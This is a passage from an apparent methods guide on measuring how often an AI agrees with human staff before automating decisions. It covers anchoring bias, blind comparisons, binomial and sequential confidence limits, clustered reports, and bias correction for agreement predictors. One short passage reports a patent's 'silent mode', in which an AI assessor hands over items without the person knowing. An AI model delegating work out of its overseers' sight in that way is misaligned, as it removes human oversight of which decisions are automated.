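People with either kind of assistance labelled more accurately than people working alone. But strong assistance raised agreement by 19 points over weak assistance while accuracy stayed about the same, and people accepted wrong labels more than twice as often. An organisation that watched only the agreement rate would have thought the AI had become much better at the job. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Without an agreement rate for the unassisted group, we also can't tell how much weak assistance had already raised agreement.

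Agreement rises further when disagreeing takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Paying a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked automation, so the measured agreement rate depends partly on who does the checking.

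Office software often creates the same imbalance by letting officers accept the AI's marking with one click but requiring a form to change it. Batch approval probably makes this worse. If one click accepts 20 markings, a tired officer can record 20 agreements after reading three reports.

People can also give an AI too little weight, which lowers agreement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports both this and a loss of effort. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 factual statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance were true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate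 was 100% than when it was 50%. In the second stage, new participants saw the AI's estimates for only some statements, and three measures of their effort were 9% to 11% lower on those statements. People who check less have fewer chances to find the AI's mistakes, so the loss of effort should raise measured agreement.

But when the AI put the chance that a statement was true above 69% or below 33%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attribute this mostly to overconfidence in what participants had found out for themselves, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. Measured agreement is therefore lower than it would be if people gave the AI the weight it deserved. It is probably still higher than it would be among people who never saw the AI's estimate, because participants made some use of it. In the second stage, they classified 72.3% of statements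 correctly with the estimates and 68.9% without any help from the AI.

If staff saw the AI's answers before deciding, an office can't correct the agreement rate by subtracting a standard amount, because the size of the error depends on the screen, the staff, the difficulty of the judgement and how confident the AI appears. It's much easier to hide the AI's answer until the person has decided.

The first decision must then stand. Measures such as making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance more than the AI's explanations did in earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, as described in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024). Users gave the most effective measures the lowest ratings, so an office should expect some complaints. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people complete eight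 tasks each, writing answers to staff questions with the help of an AI that sometimes invented facts, and tested three ways of making them think before relying on the AI's text. Participants often added the AI's text to an answer of their own that was already correct, even when the two contradicted each other. If housing staff can revise their marking after seeing the AI's answer, the office should compare the AI with the original marking.

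Decisions made before the office had an AI are already blind, since staff couldn't have seen the AI's answers, and running the AI on last year's reports costs little. The office must remove anything that reveals what staff decided, such as a note that a plumber is on the way, or the AI could copy the answer. Old decisions may also follow an outdated standard, and the archive may lack some kinds of report.

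### Cases and outcomes that nobody observes

Records are often missing because of the decisions an organisation wants to study, since a person's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the bail trial, the judge released 195 people on a signature when the formula, whose recommendation the judge had not seen, favoured cash bail. The court could later find out whether those people missed a hearing or committed a new crime. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail when the formula favoured release on a signature. Nobody can know what those 89 people would have done if released on a signature, so outcomes could help to settle only the first kind of disagreement.

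Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to avoid part of this problem. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then offended, or required bail from someone who would not have offended. Court records show only the first kind of error. But the share of people who receive bail unnecessarily equals the share of all arrested people who would not offend if released, minus the share whom the judge releases and who do not offend. The share released without offending is on record. The share who would not offend if released is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average whether or not the judge sees the recommendation, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They could therefore estimate how much the recommendations changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself, and they found no significant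 improvement. For decisions by the formula alone, which the trial did not test, they could only calculate upper and lower limits on the difference. Even so, on missed hearings and on new violent crimes, the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge.

Measuring agreement avoids much of this difficulty. The housing office only needs to know how staff would mark a report, not whether the leak would have got worse, and it can ask them to mark any report it has kept. It then learns how often the AI system agrees with staff, but not how often the system is correct.

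Earlier decisions can still keep whole cases out of the log. If call handlers send a plumber to every burst pipe without waiting for anyone to mark the report, the log of marked reports will contain few burst pipes, and the office will know little about how the AI handles them. The office should sample reports as they arrive, before anyone has sorted them, and have staff mark the selected ones based on the tenant's original words.

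A partial handover creates the same gap. Once the AI decides the high-scoring reports alone, staff mark only the low-scoring ones, and the agreement rate on new comparisons will probably fall even if the AI is as good as before. The new comparisons won't include any reports that the AI now decides unless the office keeps sending a random sample of those to staff.

### A protocol for the comparison

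For the housing office, a sound comparison could run as follows.

1. Freeze the AI. Record the model version, the instructions and any confidence threshold, and change none of them until the comparison is over. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, start again.
2. Draw reports at random as they arrive, for at least a full month, and write down each one's chance of selection. Keep every report that the draw selects. If staff may skip the confusing ones, the sample is no longer random.
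3. Have a member of staff mark each report with the same information that the AI receives and without seeing the AI's answer. Store both answers and don't allow changes.
4. Give a random subset, perhaps 100 of the 400, to a second member of staff who sees neither the AI's answer nor the first person's.
5. Only then compare the answers, and weight them if some reports had a better chance of selection than others.

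The second person provides the human benchmark and, for the same reason as the first, must not see the AI's suggestions. Beck and colleagues warn that when people have all seen the same suggestions, their agreement can overstate the quality of their labels. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

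*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how AI models respond when users disagree with them, used much of this design to check an AI that classified the responses. An expert labelled a stratified sample of 320 responses, drawn at random within each category so that all categories were covered. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the AI's. The two experts agreed on 77.5% of labels, with a kappa of 0.58. Where they agreed, the AI matched them 84% to 96% of the time on most questions, but only 44.9% of the time on a question with four possible answers about what happened to the model's original claim. When the researchers reduced that question to whether the model had kept or dropped the claim, the figure rose to 85.2%. With only one expert, they could have blamed the low score on an ambiguous question. Because two experts had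 independently given the same answers, the AI was the more likely cause, though it could still answer the simpler question.

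## Calculating what the observed agreement says about future cases

Suppose the housing office runs its comparison on 400 randomly drawn reports and the AI agrees with staff on 380. The office can then calculate the lowest plausible agreement rate across all the reports the AI would handle, and should compare that rate with the level it requires.

### The binomial model

Let p be the true agreement rate. If the office draws reports at random and independently, each one is an agreement with probability p, much as a biased coin has a fixed chance of landing heads. Any particular sequence of k agreements and n − k disagreements has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) such sequences, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability of exactly k agreements in n reports is therefore

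P(K = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The number of agreements k in n reports follows a binomial distribution, so the observed rate k/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true agreement rate. This is 1.1 percentage points when p is 95% and n is 400. Halving the standard deviation requires four times as many reports.

Some reports are harder for the AI than others, but the model still holds if the reports are drawn at random, because p averages over hard and easy reports. If the office decides in advance how many of each to include, the model is only approximate. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) shows that the usual one-sided limits are not completely reliable in that case.

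### Lower limits on the agreement rate

The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works by trying out possible values of p. If p were 90%, the office would see 380 or more agreements less than once in a thousand samples, so it can rule out 90%. If p were 94%, it would see a result that good in nearly a quarter of samples, so it can't rule out 94%. The lower limit L is the value of p at which a result at least this good has a probability of exactly δ, the failure probability:

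Σ C(n, i) × Lⁱ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing from i = k to n.

*Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) gives an equivalent form of this calculation that uses the beta distribution, so a spreadsheet can do it. With δ = 5%, BETA.INV(0.05, 380, 21) returns 0.928. The 21 is the number of disagreements plus one.

The office can therefore be 95% confident that the true agreement rate is at least 92.8%. The 95% means that if the office repeated the whole exercise many times, at most 5% of its lower limits would be above the true rate.

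If the office requires 95% agreement, 380 agreements out of 400 reports don't show that the AI meets the requirement, because an AI whose true rate was slightly below 95% would score 380 or better more than half the time. The result also falls just short of showing that the AI reaches 93.3%, the rate at which automation breaks even. The office would need at least 382 agreements to show 93.3%, and at least 388, or 97%, to show 95%.

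The limits are much looser for rare types of report. The cautious AI in the earlier example matched staff on 18 of 20 urgent reports, or 90%, but the lower limit is 72%, well below the 84% needed to make automation worthwhile.

When the office wants a range and not just a lower limit, the Wilson interval is a good choice. It keeps every value of p for which the observed rate, p̂ = k/n, lies within z standard deviations of p. Solving for p gives

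[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Suppose the AI agreed with staff on 40 of 50 reports about damp. The observed rate is 80%, and the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. At the bottom of this range the AI disagrees with staff on a third of damp reports, and at the top on a ninth.

Textbooks often give a simpler interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). It works badly for small samples and for rates near 100%. If the AI agreed on all 50 reports, the interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that the AI is certain to agree on every future report. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated AI tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap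 intervals, which come from resampling the observed cases, also did poorly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against them for samples under 100.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact method too cautious. For approving a handover, the exact limit still seems preferable, because its error rate never exceeds the failure probability the organisation has chosen, while Wilson's sometimes does. The extra caution makes little difference for the housing office, where 380 agreements in 400 give a one-sided lower limit of 92.8% with the exact method and 92.9% with Wilson's.

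### When the AI has not disagreed once

If all n reports are agreements, the exact formula reduces to Lⁿ = δ. To show an agreement rate of at least r, the office needs enough reports that rⁿ is no more than δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln r.

For r = 95% and δ = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the office needs 59 agreements with no disagreements. For r = 99% and the same δ, it needs 299.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. If n cases produce no disagreements, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 400 reports without a disagreement, the office could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.75%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with clinical trials where no patient has had a bad reaction, recommends a more general formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes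 4.6.

The smallest sample that could show 95% agreement is 59 reports, but it allows no disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 98% would pass that test only 30% of the time. Allowing one disagreement raises the required sample to 93 reports, and allowing two raises it to 124.

### Predicting the next batch

The lower limit applies to p, the long-run rate, but the manager may care more about a particular batch, such as next month's 20,000 reports. The agreement rate in that batch will differ from p by chance, just as the rate in the sample did. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) treats the n past cases and the m future ones as two independent binomial samples with the same unknown p. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the past rate and the future rate has a variance of

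p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/m = p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m).

With n = 400, m = 20,000 and an observed rate of 95%, the standard deviation is 1.10 percentage points, compared with 1.09 for p alone. The 95% prediction interval for next month is about 570 to 1,430 disagreements. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small past sample. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) points out that a larger future batch reduces the chance variation in its own agreement rate, but not the uncertainty about p left by the past sample.

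Chance affects the agreement rate more in small batches. For the next 200 reports, the rate has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, so the office should expect anything from about three to 17 disagreements. A manager who sees 15 in the first 200 shouldn't conclude that the AI has got worse.

Exact methods exist for very small numbers. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) describes one that Thatcher proposed in 1964. These methods calculate how a given total of disagreements would split between the two batches, which doesn't depend on p. Suppose the office has seen 59 reports without a disagreement and is about to hand over 59 more. If the 118 reports contained five disagreements, the chance that all five fell in the second batch would be 2.9%. With four, it would be 5.9%, so the office can't rule out four at the 5% level. Four disagreements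 in 59 would mean 93.2% agreement. So although the first 59 reports show a long-run rate of at least 95%, they don't guarantee 95% in the next 59.

The calculation changes a little when the sample comes from the batch itself. If someone checks a random 400 of 2,000 photographs, a fifth of the results are already known. *Process, Population, and Sample* (2022) corrects for this by multiplying the width of the interval by √((N − n)/N), where N is the size of the whole set. Here the factor is √0.8, so the interval for all 2,000 photographs is 11% narrower. For the 1,600 unchecked photographs alone, the formula with 1/n + 1/m still applies.

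### Checking more than once

All these limits assume that the office fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, it may be tempted to keep checking. Suppose it plans to compare 59 reports, with no disagreements allowed, and finds one. It then continues to 93, where one is allowed, and if it finds a second, to 124, where two are allowed. Each test is valid alone, but extending the sample this way raises the chance that an AI whose true agreement rate is just under 95% will pass, from 4.8% at 59 reports to 7.5% by 93 and 9.3% by 124.

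The observed rate moves up and down by luck as reports come in. If the office hands over at the first good figure, it will tend to stop when the AI has been lucky, and will approve too many AIs that don't meet the standard. Medical researchers met this problem long ago in trials where they tested the results repeatedly. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the chance of at least one false positive when each test has a 5% error rate:

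| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

The figures are for a comparison of two treatments, but other kinds of data behave similarly. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate AI models and checked it 200 times as results arrived. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false conclusion about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

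*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in most earlier specialist work on a method for verifying systems with random behaviour. The programs kept sampling until their intervals were narrow enough, and they used the full error allowance at every check. With no limit on the number of checks, ordinary intervals are certain to exclude the true value at some point.

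The simplest remedy is to plan the number of looks and divide the failure probability among them. With ten looks and a total of 5%, each look gets 0.5%. The chance of a mistake at any of the ten can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%. The number of agreements needed without a disagreement rises from 59 to

ln 0.005 / ln 0.95 = 103.3, or 104.

Testing many possible confidence thresholds on the same sample raises a similar problem, which comes up again with partial automation.

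Dividing the failure probability among the looks is safe but more cautious than necessary, because it adds up the chances of error at each look and ignores their overlap. The first 40 reports are part of the sample at every later look, so the results tend to be right or wrong together.

### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The office can therefore check the interval after every report and stop whenever it likes.

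It may seem surprising that this is possible with unlimited looks, but a bet shows how it works. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the AI's agreement rate is 95% or lower. She bets as if the rate were 99%. Each agreement multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is 95%, the average multiplier is

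0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, she loses money on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, puts the chance that she ever multiplies her money by 20 in a fair or losing game at 1 in 20 or less. The office can therefore check her balance after every report and approve the AI when it reaches $20. This takes 73 agreements in a row, and each disagreement adds about 39 more.

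If she bet as if the rate were 100%, she would need only 59 agreements, but a single disagreement would lose her all her money. The best bet depends on the AI's true rate, which nobody knows. Khosravi and Huo handle the same problem by averaging the winnings of several imaginary gamblers who stake different fractions of their money.

An older method, due to Robbins, spreads the bet over all possible rates. In the version that Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, describe, the user chooses how to weight them. With equal weights, the office keeps a value of p in its interval as long as

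(n + 1) × C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ δ.

The price of each approach looks like this for the housing office:

| Method | Agreements in a row needed to show 95% | Lower limit for 380 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 59 | 92.8% |
| Ten planned looks | 104 | 91.5% |
| Robbins's sequence, any number of looks | 158 | 90.0% |

The last row also includes an upper limit, which the other two don't, and it is looser partly because it spreads the bet over rates that the office doesn't care about. The full interval for 380 agreements in 400 runs from 90% to 98%, about 1.8 times as wide as the two-sided Wilson interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) similarly kept its intervals within twice the usual width over an enormous range of sample sizes. But halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases,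 so an interval less than twice as wide can still need many more cases to reach the usual width.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same answer as human voters in comparisons of chatbot answers. The true figure was about 62%. The paper's method, which allows constant checking, needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method that also allows it needed about 1,100. Someone who checked only once could get the same width from an ordinary random sample of about 360. In a separate test on artificial data, with 10,000 items and about 2,000 human labels, the interval was 5.4 points wide with constant checking and 3.4 points wide with a single check at the end.

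Gao and colleagues needed fewer human labels because they used three cheaper AI models to help predict those labels and to choose which items people should check. Every item had some chance of being selected, and they weighted the results to account for that chance, so the cheaper models' mistakes made the estimate less precise but did not bias it.

Much of the extra width of a confidence sequence comes from covering looks that the office will never take. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) makes the intervals narrower by guaranteeing them only between a first look and a chosen last one. An office that knows it will stop at 2,000 reports doesn't need a guarantee that extends to the millionth. But the method relies on large-sample approximations, so it is less suitable when the office has seen only a handful of disagreements. If the office can wait until a planned date to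 look, a single exact test is simpler and needs fewer reports.

Some statisticians don't consider repeated looks a problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. This starts with a prior, which describes how likely each agreement rate is before any data, and updates it with each result. The updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the data, so the office's reason for stopping doesn't affect them. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 58 agreements in a row give a 95% probability that the true rate exceeds 95%, however often the office checked the results.

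The disagreement is partly about which errors to count. If the prior accurately describes the AI systems that the office tests, at least 95% of those it approves in this way will meet the standard. But the failure probability in this section is the chance that an AI that doesn't meet the standard will pass, and repeated looks at the results increase that chance. An office that has promised its tenants a failure probability of 5% should use a method that controls it. The Bayesian guarantee also depends on the prior being accurate, and few organisations have tested enough AI systems to know what theirs should be.

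### When the AI is still learning

Both approaches assume that the AI behaves consistently while the office measures it. Some systems don't, such as the labelling tools from IBM Research that learn from each choice a person makes. Suppose the housing office's AI learns in this way, and disagrees with staff on 14 of the first 100 reports, nine of the second 100, five of the third and three of the fourth. The office could count all 400 reports or only the latest ones:

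| Reports counted | Agreements | Agreement rate | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 369 | 92.25% | 89.7% |
| Latest 200 | 192 | 96% | 92.9% |
| Latest 100 | 97 | 97% | 92.4% |
| Latest 50 | 49 | 98% | 90.9% |

The overall rate underestimates the current AI's agreement rate because it includes early disagreements from older versions that the office will never use. A shorter window is more up to date but contains fewer reports, so as the window shrinks, the lower limit eventually falls even though the observed rate keeps rising. Even the latest 50 reports come from several slightly different versions.

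A confidence sequence doesn't solve this, because when the rate changes over time, the intervals of Howard and colleagues cover the average rate so far, not the current one. Here that average is probably close to 92%, well below the current AI's rate. If the AI were getting worse, the average would overstate its current rate, which is more dangerous.

Moving windows also bring back the problem of repeated looks. If the office compared every report and handed over as soon as the AI had agreed on the latest 59, even an AI with a constant agreement rate of 90% would pass after about 5,000 reports on average, roughly a week's work for this office. Choosing the window with the best lower limit is a milder form of the same mistake.

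A manager could instead extend the trend, but this assumes that learning will continue at the same pace, which can't be confirmed from the data. Disagreements have fallen by about 40% with each hundred reports, so on that assumption the next hundred should produce about two. However, an AI that had stopped improving at a disagreement rate of 5% would still produce three or fewer disagreements in 100 reports about a quarter of the time. The decline must also level off eventually, because the AI can't learn to predict random slips by staff.

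A learning curve helps the office decide when a test is worth running. Once the curve looks promising, the office should freeze the current version and test it on new reports.

### Many reports from one building

The binomial model also assumes that knowing one result doesn't help predict another, which is often untrue for reports from the same building. When a boiler fails in a block of flats, 12 tenants may report it in similar words, and an AI that misjudges one of these reports will probably misjudge them all. The office then records 12 disagreements that all come from the same mistake.

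Bowyer and colleagues describe a standard correction, which adds a term for related cases to the usual squared standard error:

SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) × Σ (aᵢ − p̂)(aⱼ − p̂).

Here aᵢ is 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different reports from the same building. Suppose 12 of the 20 disagreements come from one building that sent no other reports, and the other 388 reports each come from a different building. The 12 reports form 132 ordered pairs, each of which adds (0 − 0.95)² = 0.9025 to the sum. The standard error rises from 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points, about the same as for 55 independent reports.

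The correction is unreliable in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

The grouping matters when the office wants to predict later months rather than estimate this one. A random sample of this month's reports gives a fair estimate for this month even if many of the reports are related, because each report is still drawn independently. But next month's breakdowns will be different and in different buildings, and a sample dominated by one boiler failure is weak evidence about them. The problem is worst when an organisation runs a pilot in a few buildings and counts every report from them.

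For planning, a simpler formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent reports that would carry the same information. If each building supplies b reports and the results within a building have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ).

If the correlation within buildings is 0.1, 40 reports from each of ten buildings provide only as much information as about 82 independent reports. Four reports from each of 100 buildings require the same amount of marking but provide as much information as about 308 independent reports.

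## Predicting agreement case by case with a second model

The AI probably matches staff more often on a dripping tap than on a long message about three different faults, but an overall agreement rate doesn't show this. An agreement predictor is a second model meant to use such differences. It learns from past agreements and disagreements to predict whether a person would agree with the AI on a new case. If it works, the office can run it on a backlog of 20,000 unmarked reports and forecast the agreement rate without asking staff to mark any of them.

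### IBM's design

The checkpoints in *Semi-Automated Data Labeling*, by Desmond and colleagues, show past agreement. In US patent 12,198,073, "Hybrid decision making automation", three of the same researchers (Evelyn Duesterwald, Michael Desmond and Kristina Brimijoin) describe how software could forecast agreement on the remaining items. Patent Leaderboard's *Evelyn Duesterwald* dates the patent to 14 January 2025.

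In this design, an AI assistant proposes labels, a person decides, and a separate program, the "AI assessor", observes both.

1. The assistant chooses a batch of unlabelled items, typically those it is least certain about, and gives each one a predicted label and a confidence score. The person then labels the batch, with or without seeing the predictions. (As explained earlier, choosing uncertain items and showing predictions can both distort measured agreement.)
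2. The assessor stores a record of each item, with the predicted label, the confidence score and whether the person agreed. The assistant also learns from the person's labels.
3. The assessor trains the agreement predictor on these records. The patent's example is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote "agreed" or "not agreed". The forest might learn, say, that people often reject the label "cat" when the assistant's confidence is below 70%.
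4. The assistant predicts a label for every remaining item, and the agreement predictor classifies each prediction as "agreed" or "not agreed".
5. The assessor takes the share of "agreed" items as its forecast and compares it with a preset level. The patent suggests 95%, or a higher figure such as 99% for high-stakes decisions.
6. If the forecast reaches the level, the assessor advises the person to delegate the remaining items. In "silent mode" it hands them over itself, without the person knowing. If the forecast falls short, the assistant chooses another batch.

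The patent also allows looser definitions of agreement, such as counting a match when the person's label is one of the assistant's top two guesses. Top-two agreement would be a poor test for deciding when to automate, because an automated system has to apply its first guess.

The patent presents the forecast as an alternative to showing people more examples and measuring their agreement. This would save a lot of work, but the patent describes no experiment comparing the forecast with people's later decisions, and its percentages are only illustrations. The abstracts of IBM's demonstrations give no such figures either. Desmond and colleagues gave 54 people different kinds of assistance, but they measured the effect on people's labels, not the accuracy of the forecast. So these documents give no evidence that the predicted share is accurate.

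### How accurately models predict people's reactions

Several other labelling systems use a second model to check the first. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes systems in which a "verifier", such as a random forest trained on human labels, scores the AI's labels, and the scores are used to select which ones people redo. A weak verifier leaves some errors in place and wastes some human effort. In IBM's design, a weak predictor could cause every remaining item to be handed over.

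Recent studies of similar predictions have had very mixed results. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that answers clinicians' questions about patient records at an academic medical centre. Clinicians could rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained a model to predict, before the AI answered, whether the answer would get a thumbs down. They tested the model on the following 19 weeks of feedback, retraining it each week.

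The model's AUROC was 0.719. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rejected query gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With a cut-off chosen for overall accuracy, the model was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 60.7% for always predicting acceptance.

Much of the information that helped the prediction was about who was asking. A model using only the query's text had an AUROC of 0.618, and adding the clinician's role, the department and the AI model in use raised it to 0.719. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. A housing office should therefore probably record who marked each report. But the hospital's figures may not apply to all its clinicians, because they left feedback on only 1.6% of interactions.

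In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when people would step in while an AI agent did tasks on websites for them. The best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as always predicting that the person would not step in. Judging by its scores, it caught eight of 37 interventions and raised eight false alarms. The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the untrained models were far less accurate than always predicting no intervention.

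Even so, users rated an agent that used predictions to decide when to ask for help 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version. A predictor may be good enough to decide when to interrupt someone, where a mistake does little harm, but still too weak to forecast an agreement rate.

Predictions about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project's code, look much better. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.960 for predicting whether a project would merge changes written by AI agents, compared with 0.878 for changes written by people. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) used only information available when someone opened the request, and its best models had F1 scores above 0.95. That score is less impressive if projects accept most requests, because a model that always predicted "accepted"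 would score 0.947 if 90% of requests were accepted.

Accuracy also depends on which predictions one counts. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether users would let an AI agent have particular data. The model was right on 94.4% of its high-confidence predictions. It was right 66.9% of the time when it had no history of a user's choices, and having one to four past choices improved that accuracy by 10.8%.

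Some disagreements are hard to predict because people disagree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares AI and human labels across 14 studies and finds that AI models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about. The models also disagree with one another more on those texts, so an office could run several models on each report and give their disagreement to the predictor as a warning sign. But if three officers would split two to one over a damp bedroom, nobody can reliably predict whether the AI will match whichever officer is on duty. A predictor can at best give a probability, which IBM's method reduces to "agreed" or "not agreed".

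### Why counting predicted agreements is biased

Suppose the AI would agree with staff on 90% of the 20,000 reports in the backlog, giving 18,000 agreements and 2,000 disagreements. The agreement predictor correctly classifies 99% of the agreements but only half of the disagreements. It therefore predicts "agreed" for 17,820 of the agreements and 1,000 of the disagreements, a total of 18,820 reports, or 94.1% of the backlog.

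Under the costs used earlier, the office breaks even at 93.3%. A manager who believed the 94.1% would expect to save about $9,000 by handing over the backlog, but the office would lose $40,000.

The predictor's two kinds of error cancel out only if they are equally common. Here it mistakes 1,000 disagreements for agreements and only 180 agreements for disagreements. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) attributes the bias of "classify and count", the standard name for estimating how common something is by counting a model's predictions, to this imbalance. An agreement predictor is especially prone to it because a comparison sample of 400 reports with 95% agreement contains only 20 disagreements to learn from, and "agreed" is usually the safest guess.

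Guo and colleagues' best model had the same problem. It predicted 16 interventions when there were 37, so counting its predictions would give an estimate that people left the agent alone on 93.6% of steps, when the true figure was 85.3%.

The size of the bias depends on the true agreement rate. For a predictor that recognises 99% of agreements and half of disagreements, the figures are:

| True agreement rate | Share predicted "agreed" |
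|---|---|
| 80% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 96.6% |
| 98% | 98.0% |

The forecast is nearly right for a very good AI and much too high for a poor one. For each percentage point that true agreement falls, the forecast falls by only about half a point. If the office used the patent's 95% level with this predictor, it would approve any AI with a true agreement rate above 91.8%. At the 99% level, it would approve only an AI that never disagreed with the human decisions.

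The count also depends on where the office sets the predictor's cut-off. Unell and colleagues report results for several cut-offs on 427 test queries, of which clinicians accepted 60.7%:

| Risk score needed to predict a rejection | Predicted rejections (168 actual) | Predicted acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 25 | 94.1% |
| 0.565 | 135 | 68.4% |
| 0.365 | 263 | 38.4% |
| 0.206 | 346 | 19.0% |
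| 0.102 | 415 | 2.8% |

The researchers chose these cut-offs to avoid false alarms or to catch more rejections, and didn't use them to estimate the acceptance rate. But the same model, with the same AUROC, could produce almost any forecast depending on the cut-off, so a good AUROC doesn't make the count accurate.

### Correcting the count

The office can remove the bias if it knows how often the predictor makes each kind of error. Let A be the true agreement rate and q the share of cases that the predictor calls "agreed". Let t be the true-agreement rate, the share of real agreements that it calls "agreed", and f the false-agreement rate, the share of real disagreements that it calls "agreed". Then

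q = A × t + (1 − A) × f = f + A × (t − f),

and solving for A gives

A = (q − f) / (t − f).

With the figures above, this is (0.941 − 0.5) / (0.99 − 0.5) = 0.441 / 0.49 = 90%, the correct answer.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) derives the formula in this form and calls it the "adjusted count". It is also called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978, but *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces it back to at least 1966. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to tests in which one AI model judges another's answers and people check some of the judgements.

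To estimate t and f, the office needs human decisions on cases the predictor was not trained on. Suppose it draws 400 reports at random from the backlog and has staff mark them blind. The AI agrees with staff on 360, and the predictor labels 356 of these "agreed". It also labels 20 of the 40 disagreements "agreed". So t is 98.9%, f is 50%, and the corrected rate is 90.2%.

This estimate is rather fragile because f comes from only 40 disagreements. If the predictor had called 24 of them "agreed", the corrected rate would have been 87.7%, and with 16 it would have been 91.9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when t and f are close together. If a predictor called 99% of agreements and 90% of disagreements "agreed", the correction would divide by 0.09, which would magnify any error in the count elevenfold and could produce a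 rate above 100%.

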